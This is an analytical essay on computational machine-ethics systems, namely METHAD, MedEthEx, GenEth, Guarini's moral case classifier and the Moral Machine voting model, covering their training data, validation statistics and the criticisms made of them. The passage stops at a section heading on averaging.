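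Meier and colleagues chose committee decisions, which they consider adequate for an algorithm that is supposed to replicate what ethical advisory bodies typically recommend.

To reduce the influence of any one region or country, the team took 69 cases from seven collections published between 1989 and 2017 instead of using its own hospital committee's records. The books often suggested a solution, which the team used as the label. Where they did not, the institute's ethicists entered the decision they thought committees would most likely make, so those labels are one team's predictions rather than actual committee decisions.

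The main article does not report how many labels are of each kind, and it summarises the result as agreement "with our ethicists". METHAD's criterion validity is therefore its agreement with a standard that mixes the two kinds. The article also describes each label as a recommendation or a rejection, but one of its illustrations uses a label of 0.6, which suggests that some labels were graded.

Casebooks are also a limited source because their authors choose cases for teaching, and a case that illustrates a principle well may be easier than those that reach a committee. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), which funded the project, planned to use easier cases. Its project description, *METHAD*, envisages cases with a "common understanding" of the permissible answers, followed by a test on "new, but similar cases". Good results on such cases are only weak evidence of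 how the system would perform on cases that divide a committee.

### The test

The team enlarged the collection by copying the original cases and changing one value in each copy. For example, a copy of the leukaemia case might have a lower chance of a cure. These copies help the algorithm learn which factors matter in which situations. No casebook contains solutions for them, so the team presumably had to decide on their labels.

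The team tested METHAD using three-fold cross-validation. They divided the cases into three parts with the same proportions of each case type, fitted the model to two parts and tested it on the third, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Because a genetic algorithm depends partly on chance, they fitted ten models for each split, thirty in all, and averaged the results. An output of 0.5 or more counted as approval of the treatment.

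On average, the outputs differed from the labels by 0.11 in the training cases and 0.23 in the held-out cases. The agreement rates were 92% and 75%, respectively.

| Case type | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on held-out cases | Average error on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% | 0.22 |
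| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% | 0.18 |
| Request or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% | 0.32 |
| Withholding or withdrawal of treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% | 0.30 |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% | 0.23 |

A smaller average error doesn't always mean a higher agreement rate. In an example from Meier and colleagues, an output of 0.45 for a case labelled 0.6 counts as a wrong verdict, although it misses by only 0.15. An output of 0.55 for a case labelled 1 counts as correct, although it misses by three times as much.

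### How precise is 75%?

Agreement on 75% of 69 cases means about 52 correct verdicts. If METHAD's long-run rate on cases like these were 75%, about 19 in 20 new samples of 69 cases would give a rate between about 65% and 85%. Averaging over ten models reduces the effect of luck in the search for weights, but not the uncertainty from testing on only 69 cases.

The published table gives the total as 0.75 ± 0.20. The ±0.20 matches the average of the spreads for the seven case types, weighted by the number of cases, so it describes how much results vary within a typical type rather than the margin of error on the total.

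METHAD's scores for individual types of case are much less certain than its overall score. It agreed with the labels on 92% of refusals and 60% of futile-treatment cases. But there were only eleven refusals and nine futile-treatment cases, so the plausible ranges are about 60% to almost 100% for refusals and about 30% to 85% for futile treatment. Because these ranges overlap, the data do not firmly establish that METHAD handles refusals better. The mental health score of 27% is based on three cases. If each was held out once and run through ten models, there were thirty verdicts, of which eight were correct. Random guessing would probably have done better, but three cases are too few to judge how METHAD performs in psychiatry.

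The score on pregnancy and abortion may be lower simply because METHAD considers one patient at a time, whereas these cases can involve two.

### Is there enough data for 54 weights?

Each fit used two thirds of the collection, or about 46 original cases, to set 54 weights, so many different maps will generally fit equally well. The altered copies narrow the choice, but less than the same number of new patients would, because each copy changes only one value of an existing case. Agreement fell from 92% in training to 75% on held-out cases, as one would expect from overfitting. Meier and colleagues say that small datasets usually produce such a gap and that METHAD would need hundreds of new cases to become more robust.

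Comparing the weights across the thirty fits could help show how far the cases determine them. If the link from decision-making capacity to autonomy had a similar weight in nearly all the fits, that weight would deserve some trust. If it varied widely while the agreement rate stayed the same, the weights of a single map would reveal little about how ethicists think. The average score doesn't show which is true, or what a hospital should do when two equally accurate maps give opposite advice.

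The altered copies could also have inflated the model's score on held-out cases. If the original leukaemia case is in the training set and a copy with a slightly lower chance of a cure is in the test set, the model has already been trained on nearly the same case and answer. The team could have prevented this by dividing the original cases first and adding copies only to the training set. The main article does not specify whether they did. It reports results for 69 cases, which suggests but does not establish that copies were not counted as test cases.

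### Missing comparisons

The main article does not compare METHAD with a simpler method. A program that always gave the more common answer would agree with at least half the labels. If 45 of the 69 labels favoured treatment, for instance, a program that always approved treatment would agree with 65% of them, which is at the edge of METHAD's margin of error.

A stronger baseline would be a rule that recommends against treatment when a competent adult refuses it, and otherwise recommends whatever promises the greater medical benefit. Since the patient's wishes and the medical benefit rarely conflicted in the training cases, this rule might do about as well as the map. Testing it on the same 69 cases would take an afternoon. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much the 54 fitted weights contribute.

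The main article doesn't report how often the team's ethicists agree with each other. That rate limits how well any model can match them, so without it, 75% could be close to the limit or far below it.

### The correction for competent refusals

METHAD did well in early trials except on cases where competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, which were rare in its training data. In these cases, it consistently rated treatment against the patient's will 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' label. If the label is 0, an error of 0.3 still leaves the output against forced treatment, but an error of 0.6 changes it to approval.

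In the published scores, refusals have the highest agreement rate of any type of case and an average error of only 0.18, so the scores seem to come from after the team added cases in which autonomy decides the outcome. The developers chose those cases after seeing METHAD fail on refusals. The improved score therefore shows that the repair worked on refusals, but it doesn't show how METHAD would handle a type of dilemma that nobody has thought to check.

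The correction could be seen as calibration or as the team writing a prior moral view into the map. It is like adjusting scales against a known weight, if one accepts the consensus of ethicists as the known weight. The collection already included refusals, with labels that upheld the patient's choice, so the new cases reinforced an existing verdict. The team could reasonably regard the shortage of refusals as an accident of the sample.

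But no single mix of cases is correct, and the mix affects the weights. The developers already had a view of what METHAD should recommend for these patients, and they changed the collection of cases to bring its outputs closer to that view. The strength of autonomy in the finished map therefore partly reflects their prior conviction. If that conviction is right, as most ethicists think, the change makes METHAD a better adviser. However, the map is not independent evidence of how much autonomy should count.

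Meier and colleagues could have included the conviction more directly, as a rule. Their own example of a rule-based program has a rule that doctors should follow the preferences of a fully capable adult. They decided against such programs because clinical cases need more nuance than true and false, and because a complete list of rules would be long and convoluted. Those reasons don't apply to competent refusal, which they themselves describe as a right enshrined in law. Additional training cases only make the right result more likely, while a single rule for refusals, applied before the map, would guarantee it and let everyone see which moral view the rule expresses.

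They may also have side effects. In the earlier two-factor model, counting the refused transfusion twice lowers the output for that case from 0.33 to 0.20, as intended. But it also raises the output from 0.33 to 0.40 for a useless treatment that the patient demands, because the larger weight on the patient's wish applies to both cases. Most ethicists hold that a competent patient may refuse almost any treatment but cannot oblige doctors to provide one that does not work.

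METHAD has more concepts and links than the two-factor model, so it may not behave the same way. Still, futile treatment has the lowest agreement rate of any type apart from mental health. The main article gives no scores from before the correction, so readers cannot tell whether the added cases contributed to the low rate.

### Subjective inputs

Meier, Hein and colleagues list 26 commentaries on METHAD on the project's web page. They answered some of them in *Clinical Ethics* in October 2022. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, their reply divides the commentaries into concrete criticism of METHAD's development and the more general debate about whether anyone should use such systems. The original article had already addressed several of the concrete points.

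Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the inputs are subjective, so METHAD's advice will vary with the person who enters them. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that some values are open to interpretation and want patients to help enter the more personal ones. For quality of life, they let users choose among several standard questionnaires, since each works best for particular illnesses. This makes medical sense, but it also means that two doctors can enter different numbers for the same patient if they choose different questionnaires.

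The published test could not detect this problem because the team coded every case itself and entered the values and the label at the same time. Someone who knows that the casebook upholds a refusal may unintentionally rate the patient's capacity a little higher, which makes the numbers fit the label better than they should. A doctor with a new patient has no known answer to influence the ratings. To measure the effect, the team could ask several clinicians to code the same stories without seeing the solutions and then compare METHAD's outputs. If the outputs varied widely, the agreement rate would partly reflect how the team coded the cases.

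### The missing midpoint and the emphasis on outcomes

Coin and Dubljević also criticise METHAD for having no neutral midpoint. An output of exactly 0.5 counts as approval, which they see as a bias towards intervention. A concept without any input has the value 0.5, so METHAD does recommend treatment when it has no reasons either way. But few outputs will be exactly 0.5, so counting them as disapproval instead would hardly change the agreement rate.

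Forcing a yes or no on every case near the threshold matters more, and it can produce errors in both directions. Meier and colleagues point out that users see the number, so they can tell which cases are borderline and need closer scrutiny. This is a fair defence of the advice, but the 75% score still treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same verdict. The team could have counted outputs between 0.4 and 0.6 as no recommendation and reported how often METHAD was right outside that range. It could also have reported how many errors favoured treatment, which would test the charge of bias directly.

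A METHAD output of 0.5 might also come from either missing information or strong reasons on both sides. In the first case a doctor could look for more information, but in the second she would have to make a decision. Coin and Dubljević's own approach, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, rates the person who acts, the act and its results separately from −2 to +2. In their description, a 0 for the agent indicates that information is missing. They would at first let machines decide only when the three ratings are all positive or all negative, a cautious rule that excludes the dilemmas for which hospitals need a committee.

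Coin and Dubljević's other main objection is that METHAD puts too much emphasis on consequences. The program asks about effects on length and quality of life twice, once as benefits and once as harms, but leaves out fairness. They suspect that this also favours intervention. However, the number of questions does not determine how much consequences count, because fitting could give ten questions about outcomes small weights and one question about refusal a large weight. There are also reasons to ask about benefits and harms separately, since they belong to different principles in Beauchamp and Childress's scheme and a drug can prolong life while causing pain.

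The early results give the objection some support, however, because medical benefit outweighed competent refusal before the correction. Leaving out fairness could also make METHAD favour treatment, since scarcity is usually a reason to withhold a treatment from someone. These points suggest the direction of a possible bias, but its size is unknown without a count of METHAD's errors in each direction.

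### Can METHAD be better than a committee?

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues compare METHAD with programs that look for lung cancer in scans. Such a program can outperform radiologists because its training data include early scans in which they saw nothing but later tests found cancer, so it can learn to recognise signs that they missed. A program trained only on the verdicts of ethics committees has no comparable source of correction. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues argue that it can, at best, learn to emulate the committees.

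The argument is convincing for errors that all committees share. If committees generally underestimate how well people live with a disability, METHAD will learn to do the same. But Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that a model trained on the verdicts of many committees could even out mistakes particular to any one of them. It might then give better advice than a single tired committee, or than a doctor who has to decide at night with no committee available. METHAD is far from this, because it has only 69 cases and some of the labels are predictions of what committees would decide.

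Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also doubt that success on the training cases, which they consider rather obvious, would carry over to difficult ones. Most people would accept short-term pain for an unconscious adult who needs emergency surgery to survive, if the surgery will probably succeed. The case of Charlie Gard was much harder. As they describe it, the question was whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows whether the trade-offs that seem right in easier cases also apply here. Using a fitted map means assuming that they do, because the map has the same weights for both.

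They suggest a more modest use for hard cases, in which a program could show that treatment should end if certain factors carry the most weight and continue if others do. People who disagree would then at least see what their disagreement depends on. METHAD could support this comparison, since users can change its inputs and its developers can change its links, but its agreement rate would not matter for this purpose.

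### Use in hospitals

In 2022, Meier and colleagues suggested using METHAD to train medical students and future ethicists, and to give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases not important or controversial enough for a committee. They did not propose that it make decisions without supervision, but they thought machines might one day make ethical decisions in place of humans in some settings, such as emergencies with more urgent choices than people can handle.

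Rahimzadeh and colleagues reject that prediction. They also warn that people may rely on a program's advice more than they should. Behavioural economists have found that people tend to anchor on the first piece of evidence they receive, even if it is weak, and there are signs that people also anchor on the output of algorithms. A doctor who sees an output of 0.8 before thinking the case through may find it hard to set the number aside. This would weaken the team's safeguard, which is that a human makes the final decision. Anchoring also makes informal guidance riskier than it sounds, since patients and relatives would often receive METHAD's number without an ethicist to question it.

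Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022), in *AIgorithmic Ethics*, find no explanation of why a program is the right way to support ethical decisions. They call METHAD a classic example of "technical sweetness", a tool built without enough thought beforehand about what good or harm it might do. Slow committees are a real problem, but the published test measured only whether METHAD's verdicts matched the labels, not whether doctors decide faster or better with it.

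In 2026 Meier still gave 75% as METHAD's accuracy on unseen cases. He called this a good result for a first pilot study, but wrote that clinical use would require much higher rates of agreement. He thinks the ideal tool would combine METHAD's definite numerical judgement with the kind of verbal justification that chatbots produce. Until such a tool exists and gives much more accurate answers, he would use these systems for teaching and practising moral reasoning, and leave real decisions to humans.

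## MedEthEx and GenEth: rules induced from cases ethicists agree on

MedEthEx, a medical-ethics adviser older than METHAD, learned a short list of written conditions from cases instead of fitting weights. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built it with Chris Armen in the mid-2000s. It covers a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended, and the worker can only accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

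In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen describe starting with Jeremy, a program named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It added up the pleasure and displeasure that each action would probably cause. They moved on because most ethicists object that such a sum can justify violating one person's rights for the benefit of others. MedEthEx treats non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy as prima facie duties in Ross's sense, and learns from labelled cases which action is right when these duties conflict.

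### Scoring the two actions

Each action gets a score from −2 to +2 for each duty, where −2 means it seriously violates the duty and +2 means it satisfies it as fully as possible. One training case concerns a man who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for non-maleficence, −2 for beneficence and +2 for autonomy. Trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1 on the same three duties.

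The program uses the differences between the two actions' scores. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4 for harm, −4 for benefit and +3 for autonomy. The case is labelled "accept", so the preferred action does much worse on harm and benefit but better on autonomy.

The labels came from the views of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. There were four training cases, shown here with the differences in favour of the preferred action:

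| Refused treatment | Label | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection, refused on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief for the symptoms of a virus, refused because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add some months, refused by a man who has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
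| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, refused by a man whose doctor thinks he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Only the man with the infection makes what the team regards as a fully autonomous decision.

### Inducing the rule

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that searches for logical conditions true of every positive example and no negative one. The positive examples here are the four rows of the table. Reversing the signs in each row produces four negative examples, in which the rejected action takes the place of the preferred one.

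The rule consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for each of the three differences. An action is preferable if it satisfies any clause. The search starts with a clause whose minimums are all −4, the lowest possible value, so all eight examples satisfy it. The program then raises the minimums until no negative example satisfies the clause. If this also excludes some positive examples, the program adds another clause to cover them. The following steps reproduce the published rule.

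1. **The antibiotic.** Raising the minimum for autonomy to 3 excludes all four negative examples. It also excludes every positive example except the antibiotic case, so the program needs more clauses.
2. **The virus.** A new clause starts at −4 throughout. A minimum of −1 for autonomy excludes the reversed antibiotic and virus cases, −1 for non-maleficence excludes the reversed chemotherapy case, and −3 for beneficence excludes the reversed surgery case.
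3. **The chemotherapy.** A minimum of −2 for autonomy excludes the reversed antibiotic case, and a minimum of 1 for non-maleficence excludes the other three.
4. **The surgery.** A minimum of −2 for autonomy again excludes the reversed antibiotic case, and a minimum of 3 for beneficence excludes the rest.

Under this rule, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

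The clause from the antibiotic case is enough to settle the case of the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. If her decision is fully autonomous, the worker must accept it, however much harm will follow. MedEthEx therefore guarantees a result that METHAD's added training cases only made more likely.

A weighted sum of the differences could not replace the rule, as Anderson and Anderson have argued since their early papers. In the chemotherapy case, differences of 2 for harm and 2 for benefit outweigh a difference of 2 for autonomy. Doubling every difference would not change the verdict of a weighted sum, so 4 and 4 must outweigh an autonomy difference of 4, and therefore also one of 3. But the antibiotic case has exactly those differences of 4, 4 and 3, and its label is "accept", so no set of positive weights can reproduce both labels. This weakens the complaint by METHAD's developers that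 true-or-false rules lack nuance, since the rule captures a distinction here that simple weights miss.

### What four cases can support

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because harm and lost benefit each have three levels and the decision either is or is not fully autonomous. Four of the cases have training labels, and Anderson and colleagues cite the rule's coverage of the other 14 as a strength of their approach.

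Most of those 14 need no learning. If a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient will die, then she should also accept one when less is at stake. That settles the eight other cases with a fully autonomous decision. The remaining nine cases, in which the decision is not fully autonomous, look like this under the learned rule:

| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
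|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | Accept | Accept (training case) | Try again (training case) |
| **Some harm** | Try again | Try again (training case) | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Comparing stakes in the same way settles four more of these. The only cases the labels don't settle are the two in the left-hand column where accepting the refusal causes harm but no loss of benefit. For example, a frightened patient might refuse an injection that would prevent some harm without improving his quality of life.

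One of these two cases supports Anderson and colleagues' main philosophical claim, that the learned rule confirms Ross's view that not harming people is a stronger duty than benefiting them. Under the rule, some harm is enough reason to try again, while the loss of some benefit is not. But no training case involves harm without a loss of benefit. A different rule could count some harm as 1 and severe harm as 2, score lost benefits the same way, and require the worker to try again whenever the total reaches 2 and the decision is not fully autonomous. This rule would reproduce all four labels while treating harm and benefit as equally important, but under it the worker would accept the frightened patient's refusal.

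The four labels therefore don't support Ross's view over its rival. The program gives harm extra importance because it chooses minimums that constrain as few duties as possible. Ethicists may well agree with the resulting verdict on the injection, but then the evidence for Ross is their agreement, not the induction.

### Who scores the duties?

Much of the ethical judgement is made in assigning the scores. Under the criteria Anderson and colleagues adopt, a decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation well enough and is free of outside pressure and internal constraints, which include pain, medication, irrational fears and values that are likely to change over time. As with METHAD, the advice can depend on who enters the numbers. If a doctor suspects that the Jehovah's Witness is acting out of fear of her congregation, and scores acceptance at +1 for autonomy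 instead of +2, the autonomy difference falls from 3 to 2 and the advice changes from "accept" to "try again".

This is reasonable, because doubts about a decision are a reason to talk to the patient again. But a colleague who enters +2 has applied the same rule just as correctly, and the rule can't settle their dispute. Anderson and colleagues planned an interface that would ask the user a series of questions and turn the answers into scores. Such questions could make doctors more consistent, but someone still has to decide which answers make a decision less than fully autonomous.

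### GenEth: learning the duties as well

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a more general program that builds the list in a dialogue with an ethicist. She enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time. For each case, she names the ethically relevant features, specifies how far each is present, and labels the right action. GenEth infers from these labels whether there is a duty to increase or reduce each feature.

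If two cases have identical scores but opposite labels, GenEth detects a contradiction, and the ethicist must find a feature that separates the cases or use a finer scale. A fuzzy cognitive map fitted to the same two cases would output a value between the labels. GenEth's requirement helps when one ethicist has overlooked something, but when the labels come from two ethicists who disagree about the same facts, there may be no missing feature to find.

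Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. With this case alone, the induced rule favours whatever respects the driver's autonomy. The next case is a driver who drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take over, so the program adds a clause about staying in lane. The ethicist adds harm to people and the speed limit as features when she enters a driver speeding towards a hospital. After six cases, the rule has five clauses. An action is preferable if it does any one of the following:

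- keeps the car in its lane better;
- prevents a collision better;
- prevents harm to people better;
- keeps closer to the speed limit without doing notably worse at preventing harm;
- does not do notably worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed or harm.

Because the rule is easy to read, it is easy to find a mistake in it. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would steer her back. Taking control is preferable under one clause because it keeps the car in its lane better, but leaving her alone is preferable under another because it prevents harm better, so the rule ranks each action above the other. The rule fits all six training cases, but none of them set lane-keeping against a person's safety.

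Anderson and Anderson call such rules provisional and expect to refine them with more cases. For example, if the ethicist added the child, GenEth would have to tighten the clause on lane-keeping. But somebody has to think of the case before the car encounters it.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if it could pass for a human in written conversation. Anderson and Anderson's Ethical Turing Test adapts this comparison between machine and human, replacing the conversation with multiple-choice questions about ethical dilemmas. The machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match those of ethicists, though Anderson and Anderson set no exact threshold.

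They gave the test to five ethicists, including the one who worked on the project. It had 28 questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (The article's wording suggests 28 questions per domain, but the five ethicists gave 140 answers in total, so there were 28 questions altogether.) The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%.

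The project's ethicist agreed with the system on every question. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 of the 28 questions, or 95 of 112 answers (85%). They disagreed most about refused treatments, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson reply that this domain is ethically sensitive and that people are less likely to expect a machine to act in it.

They also report that a majority of the five ethicists sided with the system on all 28 questions, and they take this to show a consensus. The totals suggest weaker agreement. All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and the other 11 drew 17 dissenting answers. Since a majority always sided with the system, no question had more than two dissenters, so six questions must have had exactly two. The project's ethicist, who had helped to build the system, never dissented. The four outside ethicists therefore split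 evenly on those six questions, and the system had a majority only because the project's ethicist agreed with it.

About 60% of the questions were training cases. An induced rule reproduces the label of every training case by design, so these questions test whether other ethicists accept the labels, not whether the rule extends to new cases. Only about 11 questions tested that, two of them in the driving domain. One of the two concerned a driver *mildly* exceeding the speed limit, whereas the training case concerned a driver *greatly* exceeding it with no excuse. If mild speeding gets the same scores for speed as the drive to the hospital, then under the rule the car should take over here as well, since the clause on speed needs a difference of only 1.

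The test measures criterion validity, using the judgements of a handful of ethicists as the standard. It does not check the scoring, because the ethicists read sentences while the rule works on numbers that the project had already assigned. An ethicist may disagree because she rejects the rule, or because she would have scored the case differently. Anderson and Anderson think they could raise the agreement rate by rewording the questions to make the relevant features clearer. That would help if the original wording was vague. But it could also lead the ethicists to see each case as the project's ethicist did, and the test would then miss disagreements about scoring that doctors and drivers would still have.

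### Acting only where ethicists agree

Anderson and Anderson's best argument for their approach does not rely on the test. They hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect agreement in many areas where machines will work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Within those areas, a readable rule lets anyone see which clause led to an action and which training cases produced that clause. Anyone who thinks the action is wrong can then challenge the clause or a case's label. Where ethicists disagree, the program can help show whether they see different features, score them differently or rank the duties differently.

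Learning only from cases ethicists agree on avoids averaging conflicting moral views into a single weight. It also suits an adviser like MedEthEx, which can leave a disputed case to the doctor. It works less well for machines that are already carrying out a task. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that a decision not to act is also a moral choice, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia illustrates. If ethicists disagree about whether a car should take over from its driver, leaving the driver in control favours one side.

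A machine would also need to identify disputed cases, but the learned rules do not record which cases are disputed. MedEthEx's rule gives a verdict in all 18 cases, and GenEth's rule for refused treatments answered even the questions that divided the ethicists. Anderson and Anderson mention that each clause could be given a probability reflecting the size of the majority behind its training cases. A machine could then at least withhold an answer that depended on a narrow majority. It would still need labels from several independent ethicists, whereas the consensus behind MedEthEx came from three people, one of them a member of the team.

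Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later used the approach to guide actions rather than give advice, applying it to a simulated and a real robot that cares for elderly people. The Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, lists four steps: establishing cases of general agreement, working out the duties, combining them in a principle, and deploying it.

### Guarini's network: judgement without stated rules

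The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on moral cases without giving it duties or asking it for a rule. He was interested in the dispute over particularism, which the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends. Particularism is the view that people can tell right from wrong without principles, because a feature that counts against one action may count in favour of another. When critics asked how anyone could then learn morality, Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how.

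Guarini's network, the Moral Case Classifier, classifies cases in which one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case has one of six motives and one or more of eight consequences. The network receives a case phrase by phrase and holds earlier phrases in a working memory. The label is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Guarini found that the network learned far better when it also received labels for the incomplete case after each phrase.

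The simulations he published in 2013 used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 memory units and one output unit. If the memory units are fully connected to the hidden units, it has 792 weights, many more than there are training cases, although the labels for incomplete cases add some information.

Some cases resemble an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die as permissible if it frees a person from an imposed burden, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. After training on four cases of each kind, the network classified all 33 test cases of each kind in the same way. Guarini wanted to know how the network arrived at these verdicts, and did not present them as correct.

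The network had never seen a bare case such as "Jack kills Jill", but it classified killing by itself as impermissible. When he replaced the action with a meaningless placeholder and kept the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He then used the values of the 24 hidden units to measure the statistical distance between cases. A case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's final output was "impermissible". He infers that freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer but not at the output.

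Guarini concludes that the network uses contributory standards, although nobody stated any. A contributory standard specifies whether a feature counts for or against, but not how much, and other features can outweigh that feature. He argues that extreme particularism cannot explain how anyone handles new cases, because a learner who carried nothing over from earlier cases would have no basis for judging new ones. In an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he questioned whether neural networks support Dancy's view.

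Guarini's results show that a system without stated principles can follow patterns that resemble principles. They are weaker evidence about human moral judgement, because the cases combine a small stock of phrases. If killing always counts against an action in the labelled cases, any network that learns the labels will probably follow the same pattern. Dancy's view concerns features that can switch between counting for and against an action in richer circumstances. Guarini also accepts that another measure of distance might change which cases count as similar, though he thinks contributory standards would still be needed to make sense of the results.

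The two kinds of system differ most in how they can be corrected. Anyone can read in MedEthEx's rule that a fully autonomous refusal settles the matter, and an ethicist who disagrees can change that clause. Guarini had to probe his network with artificial inputs and analyse its hidden units to find out what it had learned about killing, and the hidden units alone would have suggested the wrong verdict. Correcting the network would mean retraining it on new cases and checking that its answers to the old ones had not changed.

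## The Moral Machine voting model: weights learned from online respondents

Anderson and Anderson wanted machines to act only where ethicists agree. Because ethicists often disagree, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose settling disputed cases by a kind of vote. Their system fits a separate model to each voter's answers, averages the models, and uses the averaged model to decide what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. The voters were 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016.

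### The website and its results

Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and two possible outcomes. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors clicked on one outcome to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?"

Each group had one to five characters, drawn from twenty types that included executives, athletes, homeless people, dogs and cats. A session had thirteen dilemmas. Two focused on each of six factors (gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of characters), and one was entirely random. The program also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

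In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. They calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. Young characters had a 0.49 higher probability of being spared than elderly ones, so the young survived in about three out of four such dilemmas. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Respondents also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

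The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, had a stronger preference for the young and also favoured women and fit people more. People in countries with greater economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally.

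*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the project's scores for four countries. The scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest.

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
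| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0 means that the preference for saving more people was weaker there than in any other ranked country, not that it was absent.

### From paired choices to a single set of weights

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome by a row of 23 numbers, x. The row records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total and of each of the twenty character types. Each voter has a row of 23 weights, β. The weighted sum, β·x, is the outcome's typical utility for that voter, where utility means only a score that predicts choices.

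People do not always choose the outcome with the higher score, so the model adds random variation to each utility. The variation follows a bell curve with a variance of one half, which makes the probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z

P(x preferred to z) = Φ( β·(x − z) )

where Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. Suppose a voter's weights are −1 for each adult who dies and −0.2 for each dog. (These values are invented.) An outcome that kills one adult and two dogs scores −1.4, and one that kills two adults scores −2. The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts that she will choose the first outcome with a probability of Φ(0.6), or 73%.

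To fit a voter's weights, the program looks for the β that makes her actual choices as probable as possible. If she chose xⱼ over zⱼ in dilemma j, it maximises

L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ( β·(xⱼ − zⱼ) )

The next step is to average the weights of all N voters:

β̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ βᵢ

When the car faces a new dilemma, it calculates β̄·x for each available outcome and picks the outcome with the highest value. The 1.3 million models are averaged in advance because a car with failed brakes has no time to evaluate each one. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this step only for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not determine what to do.

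The data consist of 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 choices each, which is very few for fitting 23 weights per voter. Many different sets of weights will usually reproduce all of one voter's choices, and multiplying any of those sets by ten makes the choices look even more probable. No set of weights is then the best fit, so the program has to stop early or penalise large weights. The weight for the total number of characters also cannot be interpreted by itself, because the total is the sum of the twenty counts.

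The 23 numbers also leave out whether the car swerves. Awad and colleagues mention that a respondent could follow a simple rule such as always letting the car go straight on. The voting model cannot represent this rule, so it treats the respondent's choices as preferences for whichever characters survived. Because the website assigned the groups to the two paths at random, such errors should mostly cancel out across many voters, but the result still omits the respondent's moral view.

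### What averaging does to disagreement

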